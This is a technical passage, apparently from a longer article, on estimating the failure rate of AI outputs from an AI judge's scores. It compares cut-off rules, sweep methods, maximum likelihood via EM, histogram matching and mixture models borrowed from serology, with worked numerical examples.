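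The likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score in the running example, but not in every case. In the variant above where failures have a standard deviation of 2, scores below −2.6 are also more common among failures than non-failures, so the best set of scores can include both ends of the scale. An AI judge could produce this pattern if it gave its safest scores to cleverly disguised harmful answers.

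The proof assumes that f1 and f0 are known exactly. Patrone and Kearsley's method of guessing q and then updating the cut-off works well in the running example, because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. If the J cut-off gives a first estimate of 7.5% instead of 5%, the midpoint rule gives t = 1.86 instead of 2.01, and the variance is only about 1% above the minimum.

The midpoint rule also leaves out the noise in the labelled set, which raises the best cut-off to about 2.5. An evaluator can account for this noise by using a rough estimate of q and the estimated error rates to calculate the full variance at each candidate cut-off, then choosing the cut-off with the lowest variance.

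### When J is the better guide

Collot and colleagues argue for J in the form of balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order. They want a measure that does not depend on the failure rate and gives both classes equal weight, whichever one is called positive. Accuracy and F1 each lack at least one of these properties. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled outputs are violations. Judge A has a J of 0.61 and Judge B 0.49, but B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because it makes fewer mistakes on the many non-violations. If two models' true violation rates differed by 10 points, the measured difference would be 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B.

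Their simulation supports using J to choose between judges. Each run had three judges and five models, and the chosen judge was scored on how well it ranked the models. Picking the wrong judge reduced ranking accuracy by an average of 0.033 when the choice was based on J, 0.067 when it was based on accuracy, and 0.094 when it was based on F1. When violations were very rare in the labelled set, the loss from choosing by accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from choosing by J rose only slightly.

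However, the simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate independently between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than chance. It mostly tested whether a measure can reject bad judges. Noise matters more when choosing between nearby cut-offs on one good judge's ROC curve. Collot and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that statistical corrections need a high correlation (φ) between the judge and the true labels to be efficient.

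Judges with the same area under the ROC curve can have quite different values of φ. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) reports the area and the highest φ at any cut-off for classifiers of product and film reviews. Two of the classifiers have an area of 0.95, but the highest φ is 0.77 on film reviews, where half the reviews are positive, and 0.58 on Kindle reviews, where 94% are. One human label is therefore worth about 1.7 verdicts on the film reviews and 3 on the Kindle reviews.

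J is most useful when one cut-off must be used for many models whose failure rates are unknown or very different. In the running example with known error rates, the J cut-off needs 3 times as many target outputs as the best cut-off when 1% of outputs fail, 1.7 times as many at 5%, and 1.1 times as many at 20%. A cut-off of 2, which is best when 5% of outputs fail, would need 1.6 times as many as the best cut-off for a 50% failure rate and 2.7 times as many as the best one for 80%. Tasche's 2024 paper has a similar result in a model with two normal distributions, where the variance with Friedman's cut-off is fairly even across all failure rates.

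J is also a reasonable choice when the samples are so large that noise hardly matters, particularly if the evaluator compares flagged shares without correcting them. It is a poor guide when failures are rare and the evaluator wants a precise corrected rate from a few hundred labels.

### Using every cut-off

Instead of choosing one cut-off, an evaluator can use many of them and combine the results. Forman's Median Sweep works as follows:

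1. Take each score in the target set as a cut-off.
2. Measure the sensitivity and false-positive rate at that cut-off on the labelled set.
3. Discard the cut-off if J is 1/4 or less.
4. Calculate the corrected failure rate at each remaining cut-off.
5. Report the median of these rates.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) compared 24 methods on 40 datasets in more than 5 million runs. No method was best in every case, but Median Sweep was among the best for two-class problems.

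Median Sweep has a weakness when failures are rare. It uses every target score as a cut-off, so most cut-offs fall among the non-failures' scores. In the running example, J is above 1/4 for cut-offs from −0.66 to 2.66. About three quarters of the target scores in that range are below 1, where the corrected rates are noisiest.

Kloos and colleagues designed Continuous Sweep as an improvement. The method first fits a smooth distribution, such as a normal, to the labelled failures' scores and another to the non-failures' scores, which gives smooth curves for the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. It then finds the two cut-offs where J equals a chosen minimum and averages the corrected rate over all cut-offs between them, giving equal weight to equal stretches of the score scale. The flagged share still comes directly from the target scores.

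Averaging in this way made it possible to derive a formula for the variance, assuming f1 and f0 are known, and to choose the minimum J that makes the variance smallest. The formula contains the unknown failure rate, but Kloos and colleagues found that this rate had little effect on the best minimum, so they used 50%.

They tested the method in three simulation studies, with failure rates of 30%, 50% and 90%:

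- With known normal distributions, the optimised Continuous Sweep had a lower error than Median Sweep in all 54 settings.
- With normal distributions estimated from 100 or 1,000 labels, it was the best of the sweep methods in 211 of 324 settings. In the others, Continuous Sweep with the old minimum of 1/4 was best.
- With skewed scores, it stayed ahead when the fitted distributions were also skewed. When they were normal, it fell behind Median Sweep as the skew increased.

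SLD, a method named after its three inventors that uses the whole score distribution, outperformed both sweeps in every setting. On 5,000 real test sets of 250 product reviews each, the average error was 2.3 percentage points for SLD, 2.6 for Continuous Sweep and 2.9 for Median Sweep. Neither sweep has been tested much at the failure rates of a few per cent that are common in safety evaluations, although the real test sets covered rates from 0 to 100 per cent.

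### Choosing and measuring on the same labels

If an evaluator uses the labelled set to choose the best cut-off and then uses the same labels to measure sensitivity and specificity, both will tend to look better than they are. The search favours cut-offs that happen to have several labelled failures just above them and several labelled non-failures just below, a chance pattern that new outputs will not repeat.

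The bias is easy to calculate when the cut-off is chosen to reach a target specificity. Suppose an evaluator has 400 labelled non-failures and wants a specificity of 99%, so they set the cut-off at the fifth-highest score. Four of the 400 score higher, so the measured false-positive rate is 1%. But the 400 scores divide the scale into 401 intervals, and a new non-failure is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five of the intervals are above the cut-off, so the expected false-positive rate is 5/401, or about 1.25%. In the running example, using 1% instead of 1.25% raises the estimated failure rate from 5% to 5.6%.

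One remedy is to choose the cut-off on some labels and measure the error rates on others, as Collot and colleagues recommend for anyone tuning a threshold to maximise J. This leaves fewer labels for measuring the error rates. If half the labels in the running example went to choosing the cut-off, the standard error at t = 2 would rise from 1.63 to 2.27 points. Evaluators can recover much of this loss by swapping the two halves and averaging the two corrected rates. Similarly, when the QuaPy library trains a classifier, it can estimate the error rates on held-out labels or by cross-validation.

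Another remedy is to fit a smooth ROC curve, so that a few lucky scores have less influence. De Paula and colleagues fit skewed, heavy-tailed distributions to each class and derive a standard error for the cut-off. The standard error is large when the misclassification cost hardly changes near the optimum, which means the data do not determine the cut-off well. But Ghosal points out that all these rules depend on the two score distributions, so different ways of estimating the ROC curve can give different cut-offs for the same data. Smoothing also requires modeling the scores, which many people use verdicts to avoid.

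The simplest remedy is to fix the cut-off before looking at the labels, for example from an earlier evaluation or from the wording of the judge's rating scale. A slightly wrong cut-off only loses some precision, and in the running example any value from 2 to 3 works about equally well. The choice is even easier for a judge that rates from 1 to 5, because there are only four possible cut-offs.

### The case for verdicts

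Tasche's 2021 paper shows that replacing a score with any coarser version of it, such as a yes/no verdict from a cut-off, can't reduce the lowest variance an unbiased estimate could reach, and usually raises it. SLD's results against the sweeps suggest that this loss of precision also occurs in practice.

An estimate from yes/no verdicts needs only two error rates, and an evaluator can measure both by counting. It assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, so it doesn't matter if a judge gives almost everything a 1 or a 5. Assuming the wrong shape can make an estimate less accurate. In the third simulation by Kloos and colleagues, Median Sweep, which uses only counts, outperformed the method that fitted the wrong shape.

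The choice of cut-off rule may also matter less than whether a correction is made at all. On film reviews in five sentiment classes, Firat found an average error of 14.7 percentage points for the uncorrected average of the classifier's probabilities. The error was 5.5 points for corrected counts of each review's most likely class, 6.1 for Friedman's rule and 6.3 for Median Sweep. Firat warns against treating these results as a general ranking.

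Verdicts are also easy to audit because a reviewer can reread the labelled outputs that the judge got wrong and check the whole calculation by hand.

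## Estimating the failure rate from the whole score distribution

The evaluator can also estimate the failure rate q from the scores themselves, using the mixture equation f(s) = q · f1(s) + (1 − q) · f0(s), where f is the distribution of scores in the target set and f1 and f0 are the score distributions for failures and passes. The evaluator learns f1 and f0 from the labelled set, for example as histograms, and then finds the q that makes the mixture best fit the scores in the target set.

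### The likelihood of a failure rate

For any candidate q, the mixture equation gives the probability of each target score. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of q, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the q that makes it largest. The logarithm peaks at the same q and is easier to handle:

log-likelihood = sum over target outputs of log[q · f1(s) + (1 − q) · f0(s)]

Its slope with respect to q is

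slope = sum over target outputs of [f1(s) − f0(s)] / f(s)

where f(s) is the mixture at the candidate q. A score that is more common among failures contributes a positive term, which pushes the estimate up, and a score that is more common among non-failures pushes it down. In the running example, at q = 5%, an output that scores 3 contributes +14.6 and an output that scores 0 contributes −0.9, so one of the first balances about 16 of the second.

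Differentiating again turns each term into minus its own square, so the slope can only fall as q rises. The log-likelihood therefore has a single peak, which Tasche (2021) notes is true whenever at least one target score has different densities under f1 and f0. The peak can be at q = 0 or q = 1. At q = 0 the slope is the sum of f1(s)/f0(s) − 1 over the target scores, so if their likelihood ratios average 1 or less, the estimate is exactly zero. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, maximum likelihood never gives a negative rate.

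### Expectation–maximisation

Setting the slope to zero doesn't give a formula for q. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, find the peak with expectation–maximisation (EM), an iterative method for data with missing labels. This is the SLD method that outperformed both sweeps. It starts from the failure rate in the labelled set and repeats two steps:

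1. Use the current q to calculate each target output's probability of failure, η(s) = q · f1(s) / [q · f1(s) + (1 − q) · f0(s)].
2. Replace q with the average of these probabilities.

The table shows two rounds of EM on the running example, with scores grouped into four bins. The bin counts for the 10,000 target outputs are the counts expected at a true failure rate of 5%. EM starts at 20% because the labelled set has 100 failures and 400 non-failures.

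| Score | f1 | f0 | Target outputs | η at q = 20% | Expected failures | η at q = 13.2% | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 8,072 | 4.5% | 363 | 2.8% | 224 |
| 1 to 2 | 34.1% | 13.6% | 1,462 | 38.6% | 564 | 27.6% | 403 |
| 2 to 3 | 34.1% | 2.1% | 374 | 80.0% | 299 | 70.7% | 265 |
| Above 3 | 15.9% | 0.13% | 92 | 96.7% | 89 | 94.7% | 87 |
| Total | | | 10,000 | | 1,315 | | 979 |

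In the second row, for instance, η at a failure rate of 20% is 0.2 × 0.3413 / (0.2 × 0.3413 + 0.8 × 0.1359) = 0.386, which gives 564 expected failures among the 1,462 outputs. The first round gives 1,315 expected failures in total, or 13.2%, and the second gives 979, or 9.8%. The next three rounds give 8.0%, 6.9% and 6.3%, and the tenth gives 5.2%.

EM stops when the average of η over the target outputs equals q. Dividing both sides by q shows that f1/f then averages 1. Since f is a weighted average of f1 and f0, f0/f must also average 1. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore zero, so EM stops at the peak.

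Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might get stuck at a local maximum of the likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the log-likelihood is concave for any number of classes, which rules this out. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) notes that ordinary optimisation methods can therefore replace EM.

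EM needs only the ratio f1/f0 at each score, which can be computed from calibrated probabilities. Suppose 20% of labelled outputs are failures, but 50% of those with a certain score are. The odds of failure rise from 1:4 to 1:1 at that score, so the ratio is 4. If the target failure rate is 5%, an output with the same score has a 17% chance of being a failure. An estimate made this way depends on how well the probabilities are calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* notes that EM reaches the true rate only with full calibration, and *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach* adds that without it EM does not even approximately maximise the likelihood.

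Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the correction based on a classifier's error rates. They trained a neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then varied the share of the first class in test sets of 1,000. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the correction 18.1%. When it was 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%. EM was also closer to the true rate on two of three medical datasets, all with a true rate of 20%. On the diabetes dataset, EM estimated 24.8% and the correction 31.3%.

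The comparison probably makes the correction look worse than it should. Saerens and colleagues measured the error rates on the same cases used to train the network, which tends to make false positives look rarer than they are on new data. Understating the false-positive rate makes the estimate too high, which is the error they observed at low rates. EM also relied on the overconfident network, but it overestimated by less.

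### The smallest possible variance

Tasche's 2021 paper works out how precise any estimate from the scores can be when f1 and f0 are known. It starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general theorem that limits the precision of unbiased estimates. For q, the bound is

variance ≥ 1 / (n · average of [(f1(s) − f0(s)) / f(s)]²)

The average is over the target distribution. The quantity in square brackets is one output's contribution to the slope of the log-likelihood. If these contributions are large, the likelihood falls quickly on either side of its peak, and the scores give a precise estimate of q.

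The calibrated probability makes this expression simpler. Since f1/f = η/q and f0/f = (1 − η)/(1 − q),

(f1 − f0) / f = η/q − (1 − η)/(1 − q) = (η − q) / [q(1 − q)]

The average of η over the target distribution is q, so the average of (η − q)² is the variance of η. The smallest possible variance is therefore

q²(1 − q)² / (n · Var[η(S)])

Maximum likelihood reaches this bound when the target set is large, so its precision depends on how widely the calibrated probabilities spread around the failure rate. If the judge is useless, every output has η = q, so the spread is zero and no number of scores can determine q. If the judge is perfect, every η is 0 or 1 and Var[η(S)] is q(1 − q). The formula then gives a variance of q(1 − q)/n, the same as labelling all n outputs by hand.

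In the running example, Var[η(S)] is 0.0155 and q(1 − q) is 0.0475, a ratio of 0.33. With 10,000 outputs the standard error is 0.38 percentage points, the same as about 3,260 human labels would give. The ratio is also the share of the remaining gap that EM closes in each round once it is near the answer. In the four-bin table this share is 0.30, which is why EM needed many rounds there. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds on their artificial data.

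The same quantity appears in the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true outcome. For predictions equal to η,

Brier score = q(1 − q) − Var[η(S)]

A judge with a lower Brier score on the target outputs therefore gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate. Evaluators can't measure this score because the target outputs have no labels, and the judge that scores lower on the labelled set may not do so at a different failure rate. Tasche shows that if one judge's ROC curve, drawn from its likelihood ratios, is never below another's, that judge's Brier score is at least as low as the other's at every failure rate.

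Suppose S′ is a function of S, such as a yes/no verdict or a rounded rating. Outputs that share a value of S′ may have different values of η(S), and η(S′) is the average of those values. Averaging cannot increase the variance, so Var[η(S′)] is at most Var[η(S)]. Because this variance is in the formula's denominator, the smallest possible variance of the estimate is at least as large with S′ as with S.

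Tasche's paper prints the final inequality in reverse, with the coarser score giving the smaller variance. This must be a slip, because it contradicts his own steps. He argues that a coarser score can't have a lower Brier score. Its spread therefore can't be larger, by the Brier formula, and its estimate can't be more precise, by the variance formula.

The four bins in the table above have a spread of 0.0142 and a standard error of 0.40 points, compared with 0.38 points for the full score and 0.44 points for the best single cut-off. In this example, using three cut-offs therefore removes most of the standard error added by using a single cut-off instead of the full score.

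### One formula for any function of the score

Maximum likelihood and the corrected verdict belong to the same family. Take any function g of the judge score and let μ1 and μ0 be its averages under f1 and f0. Since the target set is a mixture, the target average of g is q · μ1 + (1 − q) · μ0, and solving for q gives

q = (target average of g − μ0) / (μ1 − μ0)

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, call this the ratio estimator. It works for any g whose average differs between failures and non-failures. If g is 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it, the three averages are the flagged share, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, and the formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction. If g is the raw score, the estimate is the distance from the non-failure average to the average target score, divided by the distance from the non-failure average to the failure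 average. This is called mean matching. In the running example the non-failure and failure averages are 0 and 2, so the estimate is half the average target score.

If μ1 and μ0 are known, the variance of the estimate is Var(g) / [n · (μ1 − μ0)²], which generalises the formula for verdicts. The argument about φ also carries over. The covariance between g and the true label is q(1 − q)(μ1 − μ0), so

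variance = q(1 − q) / (n · ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between g and the true label. The best g is therefore the function of the score that correlates most strongly with the label. This is η, because the average label at each score is η, and no other function of the score, apart from a rescaled η, can track the labels as closely. Choosing g = η gives exactly the smallest possible variance in Tasche's formula.

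The next table compares choices of g on the running example, with 10,000 target outputs and both distributions known. The last column gives the number of human-labelled target outputs needed for an equally precise estimate.

| g(s) | Standard error (points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at t = 1 (highest J) | 0.58 | 1,420 |
| Raw score | 0.55 | 1,600 |
| Verdict at t = 2 (best cut-off) | 0.44 | 2,430 |
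| η for a 20% failure rate | 0.41 | 2,770 |
| η for the true 5% failure rate | 0.38 | 3,260 |

Averaging the raw score is only slightly better than using the highest-J verdict and clearly worse than using the best one, even though the raw score keeps all the information that both verdicts discard. Moving from a score of −1 to 0 changes the average as much as moving from 2 to 3, but the chance of failure rises from 0.1% to 0.7% in the first case and from 28% to 74% in the second. Most outputs are non-failures with low scores, and the variation in their scores adds noise to the average but almost no information about q. A cut-off at 2 removes this variation, and η removes nearly all of it.

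Calculating η requires q, but a wrong guess for q doesn't bias the estimate when f1 and f0 are known, because the formula holds for any g. The fourth row of the table uses η calculated for the labelled set's 20% failure rate. The average of η over the target outputs is 12.6%, which the formula corrects to 5% with a small loss of precision. An evaluator can recalculate η with the corrected rate and repeat the process until it converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

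#### How much the raw score loses

Tasche's 2021 paper compares mean matching with maximum likelihood in the same two-normal model. The target set has 100 outputs and a failure rate of 20%, and the distance between the class averages varies. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| Distance between classes | Area under ROC curve | Mean matching | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
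| 1 | 0.76 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

For a weak judge, the choice of method hardly matters because η is almost a linear function of the raw score. At a distance of 2, mean matching needs about 26% more outputs for the same precision. In the running example, which has the same distance but a failure rate of 5%, it needs twice as many. Tasche likewise found that maximum likelihood has the largest advantage when one class is much more common than the other.

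Forman, who proposed several of the cut-off rules, argued that an inaccurate classifier can still give a good estimate of a class's share because its errors can be corrected. Tasche's figures in the table support this only down to a certain level of accuracy. Raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.64 to 0.76 halves the standard error, but raising it from 0.92 to 0.98 lowers the error by only about a fifth. At a distance of 4, the standard error is already close to 4 points, which is the standard error with 100 human labels.

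#### When μ1 and μ0 come from labels

Evaluators usually have to estimate μ1 and μ0 from m1 labelled failures and m0 labelled non-failures. Vaz and colleagues derive the variance for this case:

variance = [Var(g)/n + q² · σ1²/m1 + (1 − q)² · σ0²/m0] / (μ1 − μ0)²

Here σ1² and σ0² are the variances of g within each class. As with verdicts, the non-failure term dominates when failures are rare, so a good g varies little among non-failures. With 100 labelled failures and 400 labelled non-failures, the standard error in the running example is 2.45 points for the raw score, 1.66 for η at a 20% rate, and 1.63 for a verdict at t = 2. η no longer has an advantage over a good cut-off because almost all the noise now comes from the labels. Vaz and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the smaller of the two sample sizes limits how fast any method's error can shrink.

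Vaz and colleagues compared probabilities with verdicts on five real datasets, including spam and breast cancer, with 150 labelled cases per class and true rates from 10% to 50%. Using a classifier's probabilities as g gave a lower error than using its verdicts in almost every setting. EM was competitive overall, though the ratio estimators did better on some datasets, such as bank marketing.

*Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2019) uses simulations to measure how much precision is lost by using verdicts instead of scores. Each simulation had 33 labelled failures, 67 labelled non-failures and 500 target outputs, of which about 20% were failures. The 90% confidence interval for the failure rate was on average 17.0 percentage points wide using verdicts at the highest-J cut-off, 14.2 using verdicts at the lowest-variance cut-off, and 12.1 using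 maximum likelihood on the scores. These intervals came from resampling both the labelled and the target set. When Tasche treated the score distributions f1 and f0 as exactly known, the maximum-likelihood interval shrank to 7.2 points but contained the true rate in only 75% of runs.

### Matching the histogram

The evaluator can also compare histograms, by dividing the score scale into bins and finding the share of target outputs in each. They mix the histograms of labelled failures and non-failures in proportions q and 1 − q, and choose the q whose mixture is closest to the target histogram. In the running example, the target shares in the four bins are 80.7%, 14.6%, 3.7% and 0.9%. A mixture with q = 5% matches these exactly, while q = 10% gives 77.3%, 15.6%, 5.3% and 1.7%, which has too many high scores.

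A common way to define "closest" is the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the shares. The square roots give more weight to differences in small bins, which matters when failures are rare and mostly fall in the top bins. Moreo and colleagues include a version of this method, called HDy, in QuaPy.

Minimizing the Kullback–Leibler distance instead, which is the average log ratio of the target share to the mixed share, gives the same q as maximum likelihood. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) proves that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated on the labelled data, maximum likelihood on those probabilities is equivalent to matching their distribution. With two bins, every sensible distance gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate if that estimate lies between 0 and 1.

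More bins preserve more of the variation in η but leave fewer labelled outputs in each bin. If the top bin happens to contain labelled failures but no labelled non-failures, the mixture treats every target output in that bin as a failure. If a bin contains target outputs but no labelled outputs, the mixture gives those target outputs a probability of zero, so the likelihood is zero at every q.

Tasche's 2019 simulations show how large the resulting bias can be. With a weak judge (an area of 0.76), 67 labelled failures, 33 labelled non-failures, 50 target outputs and a true rate of 5%, Hellinger matching gave an average estimate of 12.8% with four bins and 18.3% with eight. The nominal 90% intervals contained the true rate in 83% of runs with four bins and 62% with eight. When f1 and f0 were known exactly, the averages were 7.9% and 7.4%, so the additional bias with eight bins came from noise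 in the labelled histograms. These averages were still above 5% because no estimate can be below zero. Maximum likelihood, using a smooth logistic curve instead of bins, averaged 8.3% with the same labels.

Igiraneza and colleagues account for this noise. Their method, Precise Quantifier, treats every bin's share in f1 and f0 as unknown and estimates all of them together with q, so the interval for the failure rate includes the uncertainty about bins with few labels. They recommend eight bins. In their simulations, eight bins gave more precise estimates than four, but with 16 or 32 the intervals sometimes contained the true rate less often than they should, especially when the classifier was very weak or very strong.

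They also found that shifting all of a classifier's probabilities upwards, without changing their order, led to larger errors and wider intervals when the bins had equal width. Bins with equal numbers of labelled outputs were unaffected, because their edges moved with the scores. If a judge rates from 1 to 5, each rating is already a bin, and the evaluator only has to decide whether to merge ratings with few labels.

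Precise Quantifier had narrower intervals than EM when the labelled set was more than half the size of the target set. With 250 labelled and 1,000 target reviews, EM was at least as precise on two of the three review datasets. AI evaluations usually have many more target outputs than labels, so Precise Quantifier's advantage may not apply to them.

The alternative to bins is to fit a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution, to each class's scores. This needs fewer labels, but a curve of the wrong shape biases the estimate. Patrone, Binder and colleagues note in *Analysis of Diagnostics (Part I)* (2023) that developers of antibody tests often have about 100 labelled samples or fewer, too few for flexible curves to converge.

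## Mixture models fitted with few or no labels

A curve fitted to 100 labelled outputs can easily have the wrong shape, but the thousands of scores in the target set might help correct it. If failures form a hump at the high end of those scores, the hump shows where failures tend to score and roughly how many there are. A mixture model can therefore estimate f1, f0 and q together, with a few labels or none. Epidemiologists use this method when they have antibody readings but no reliable way to confirm who has been infected.

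### Fitting two normal curves

The most common version assumes that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution. Its five unknowns are q and the mean and standard deviation of each class. Sepúlveda, Stresman and colleagues (2015), in *Current Mathematical Models for Analyzing Anti-Malarial Antibody Data*, fit it with expectation–maximisation. Each round updates q as it would if the curves were known, then updates the curves. The new mean and standard deviation for the failures are calculated from all the target scores, with each score weighted by its η. Those for the non-failures are calculated the same way, with weights of 1 − η.

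Labelled outputs can be included by fixing their η at 1 or 0.

With known curves the log-likelihood has a single peak, but with unknown curves it can have several, so Sepúlveda and colleagues recommend running EM from different starting values. The likelihood also grows without limit if one curve shrinks onto a single score, so the evaluator has to set a minimum standard deviation. Swapping the two curves gives the same fit, so without labels the evaluator has to assume that the higher-scoring curve represents the failures.

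The running example shows how weakly the scores can determine q. The table compares it with two other mixtures that have the same overall mean, variance and skewness. Within each mixture, the two classes have equal standard deviations. The last four columns give the expected number of outputs, out of 10,000, above each score.

| Failure rate | Non-failure mean | Failure mean | Standard deviation | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
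|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 2.35 | 1.02 | 1,922 | 446 | 95 | 16 |
| 5% | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1,928 | 466 | 92 | 12 |
| 8% | −0.04 | 1.73 | 0.98 | 1,940 | 483 | 86 | 8 |

The counts in the middle row have standard errors of about 39, 21, 10 and 3. Every count in the other rows is within about 1.3 standard errors of the corresponding count in the middle row, so an evaluator with 10,000 unlabelled scores could not confidently rule out a failure rate of 3% or 8%. The fit would be even less certain if the two classes could have different standard deviations.

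### What makes the mixture identifiable

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different score distributions, so that unlimited data would reveal the true values. A mixture of two normal curves is identifiable once the evaluator decides which curve represents the failures. A mixture whose curves can have any shape is not identifiable. Ladouceur, Rahme and colleagues (2011) point out in *Modeling continuous diagnostic test data using approximate Dirichlet process distributions* that any person could then belong to either class regardless of their test result. They also warn that very flexible curves can pull the estimated prevalence towards 50%.

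Ladouceur and colleagues simulated tests with areas under the ROC curve of 0.70 and 0.90 and a prevalence of 25%. A sample of 400 people was too small for accurate estimates, even with strong and correct prior information about both curves. A larger sample reduces noise but cannot distinguish between two models that predict the same scores.

A sample of known non-failures provides some of the missing information. For an AI model, these could be answers that a human has checked, or answers to harmless prompts if their scores resemble those of the other non-failures. Since f1 can't be negative, the mixture equation gives a minimum for q at every score:

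q ≥ 1 − f(s)/f0(s)

In the running example, this minimum approaches 5% at the lowest scores, which failures almost never receive. Half the non-failures score below 0, so an evaluator who knows f0 exactly would expect 5,000 target outputs there if nothing had failed. The evaluator finds about 4,760, which gives an estimate of 4.8% with a standard error of 1.0 point. Counting only scores below −1 removes nearly all of the bias but raises the standard error to 2.3 points. This method needs no labelled failures and no assumption about the shape of f1, except that failures rarely score low.

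A second judge also helps if its errors are independent of the first judge's. Suppose the evaluator cuts both judges' scores into verdicts and knows both false-positive rates. For each judge, the flagged share minus the false-positive rate equals q · J. The covariance between the two verdicts is q(1 − q) times the product of the two values of J. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two differences therefore gives

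(1 − q)/q

In the running example, two such judges with a cut-off of 2 have a flagged share 2.39 points above their false-positive rate, and a covariance of 0.0108. The covariance is about 19 times the square of that gap (0.0239²), so q is 1/20, or 5%. But two AI judges built on similar models could easily make the same mistakes. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.1 within each class, the same calculation gives 3.9%, and if the correlation is 0.5, it gives 2.0%.

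Covariates, which are other facts about each output or person, can also help. If ordinary and adversarial prompts have different failure rates but the same f1 and f0, the difference between their score distributions is proportional to f1 − f0. Many pairs of curves fit the same difference, so this comparison does not determine q by itself, but it adds information to a model that already assumes a shape for the curves. Pfeiffer, Gail and Brown (2000), in *Probability of Helicobacter pylori Infection Based on IgG Levels and Other Covariates*, combined covariates with an assumed shape in a study of a stomach bacterium in Shandong, China. They fitted a two-component mixture in which a logistic regression on personal characteristics set each person's probability of infection. The cut-off that minimised misclassification under their model was slightly lower than the standard one.

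### Mixtures in serology

Mixture models are most useful when there is no trustworthy cut-off. *Seroprevalence and Risk Factors for Human Herpesvirus 8 Infection, Rural Egypt* used a mixture model because no standard test for that virus exists. The researchers had previously chosen cut-offs by looking at the distribution of readings, which they considered subjective. With the mixture model, they counted a person as infected if the model gave a probability of infection above 0.5. Choosing other component shapes changed the classification of at most 4 of 734 people.

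*Estimating prevalence from dried blood spots without using biological cut-offs* (Léon, Pillonel and colleagues, 2019) fits a mixture model to hepatitis C readings from 1,242 drug users in France. The manufacturer's cut-off was for serum, not dried blood. The model lets the infected share vary with age and gives a prevalence of 43.3%, compared with 39.9% using the serum cut-off. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

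Bouman and colleagues also fitted mixtures to their simulated surveys of 10,000 people. Each survey came with 5,000 control sera from uninfected people and 5,000 case sera from infected people. The readings followed skewed gamma distributions, and the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.8 to 1. They estimated f0 and f1 by fitting smooth curves with no fixed shape to the control and case sera, so this comparison used 10,000 labelled sera per survey.

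The mixture's estimates varied less than those from the corrected verdicts and were never negative. The advantage was largest when infections were rare, as failures are in many safety evaluations, or when the test was weak. Bouman and colleagues also tested a Bayesian method that estimates the infection rate, sensitivity and specificity together from verdicts. It slightly overestimated the infection rate under those conditions, and its intervals were wider than the mixture's.

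They then simulated an epidemic in which the infected share rose from 1.5% to 15%. Estimates from uncorrected verdicts understated this tenfold rise. Estimates from corrected verdicts were right on average but varied widely, and those from the mixture model were more reliable.

The mixture model still needed many labelled samples. Bouman and colleagues counted a survey as successful if its estimate was within 25% of the true rate and the true rate was within two standard deviations of the estimate. With 10,000 people per survey and an infection rate of 8%, 90% of surveys succeeded only if the model had enough labelled serum samples. It needed 750 known negatives and 750 known positives when the test's area under the ROC curve was 0.975, and 2,500 of each when it was 0.9. If 5% of an AI's outputs were failures, finding 750 failures would mean labelling about 15,000 random outputs.

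More target data can replace some of the labels. When the area under the ROC curve was 0.975, a survey validated on 750 sera of each kind needed 3,000 people, while one validated on 2,500 of each needed 1,000. But when the area was below 0.9, even 10,000 people and 5,000 sera of each kind were not enough to reach 90% success.

### Rare failures and the tail of f0

When failures are rare, fitting a mixture without labels means separating a small group of failures from the highest-scoring non-failures. In the running example, 92 outputs score above 3, of which about 79 are failures and 13 (14%) are non-failures. This split depends on the normal curve being accurate far out in its tail.

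Suppose the non-failures instead follow Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. The share of non-failures above 2 rises from 2.3% to 3.7%, and the share above 3 from 0.13% to 0.67%. Now 63 non-failures score above 3, where they make up 44% of the outputs. If the evaluator still uses the normal curves, the maximum-likelihood estimate from the four score bins used earlier is 7.5% instead of 5%. If the model never fails, the estimate is 2.8%.

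The evaluator could check the tail with labelled non-failures, but this takes many labels. Among 400 non-failures, about 9 would score above 2 if the curve were normal and 15 if it were the heavier-tailed one. The standard error is about 3, so a sample of this size could easily miss the difference. Allowing heavier tails or skew in the model reduces the bias, but it also makes f0 more flexible, so the model can count some real failures as non-failures.

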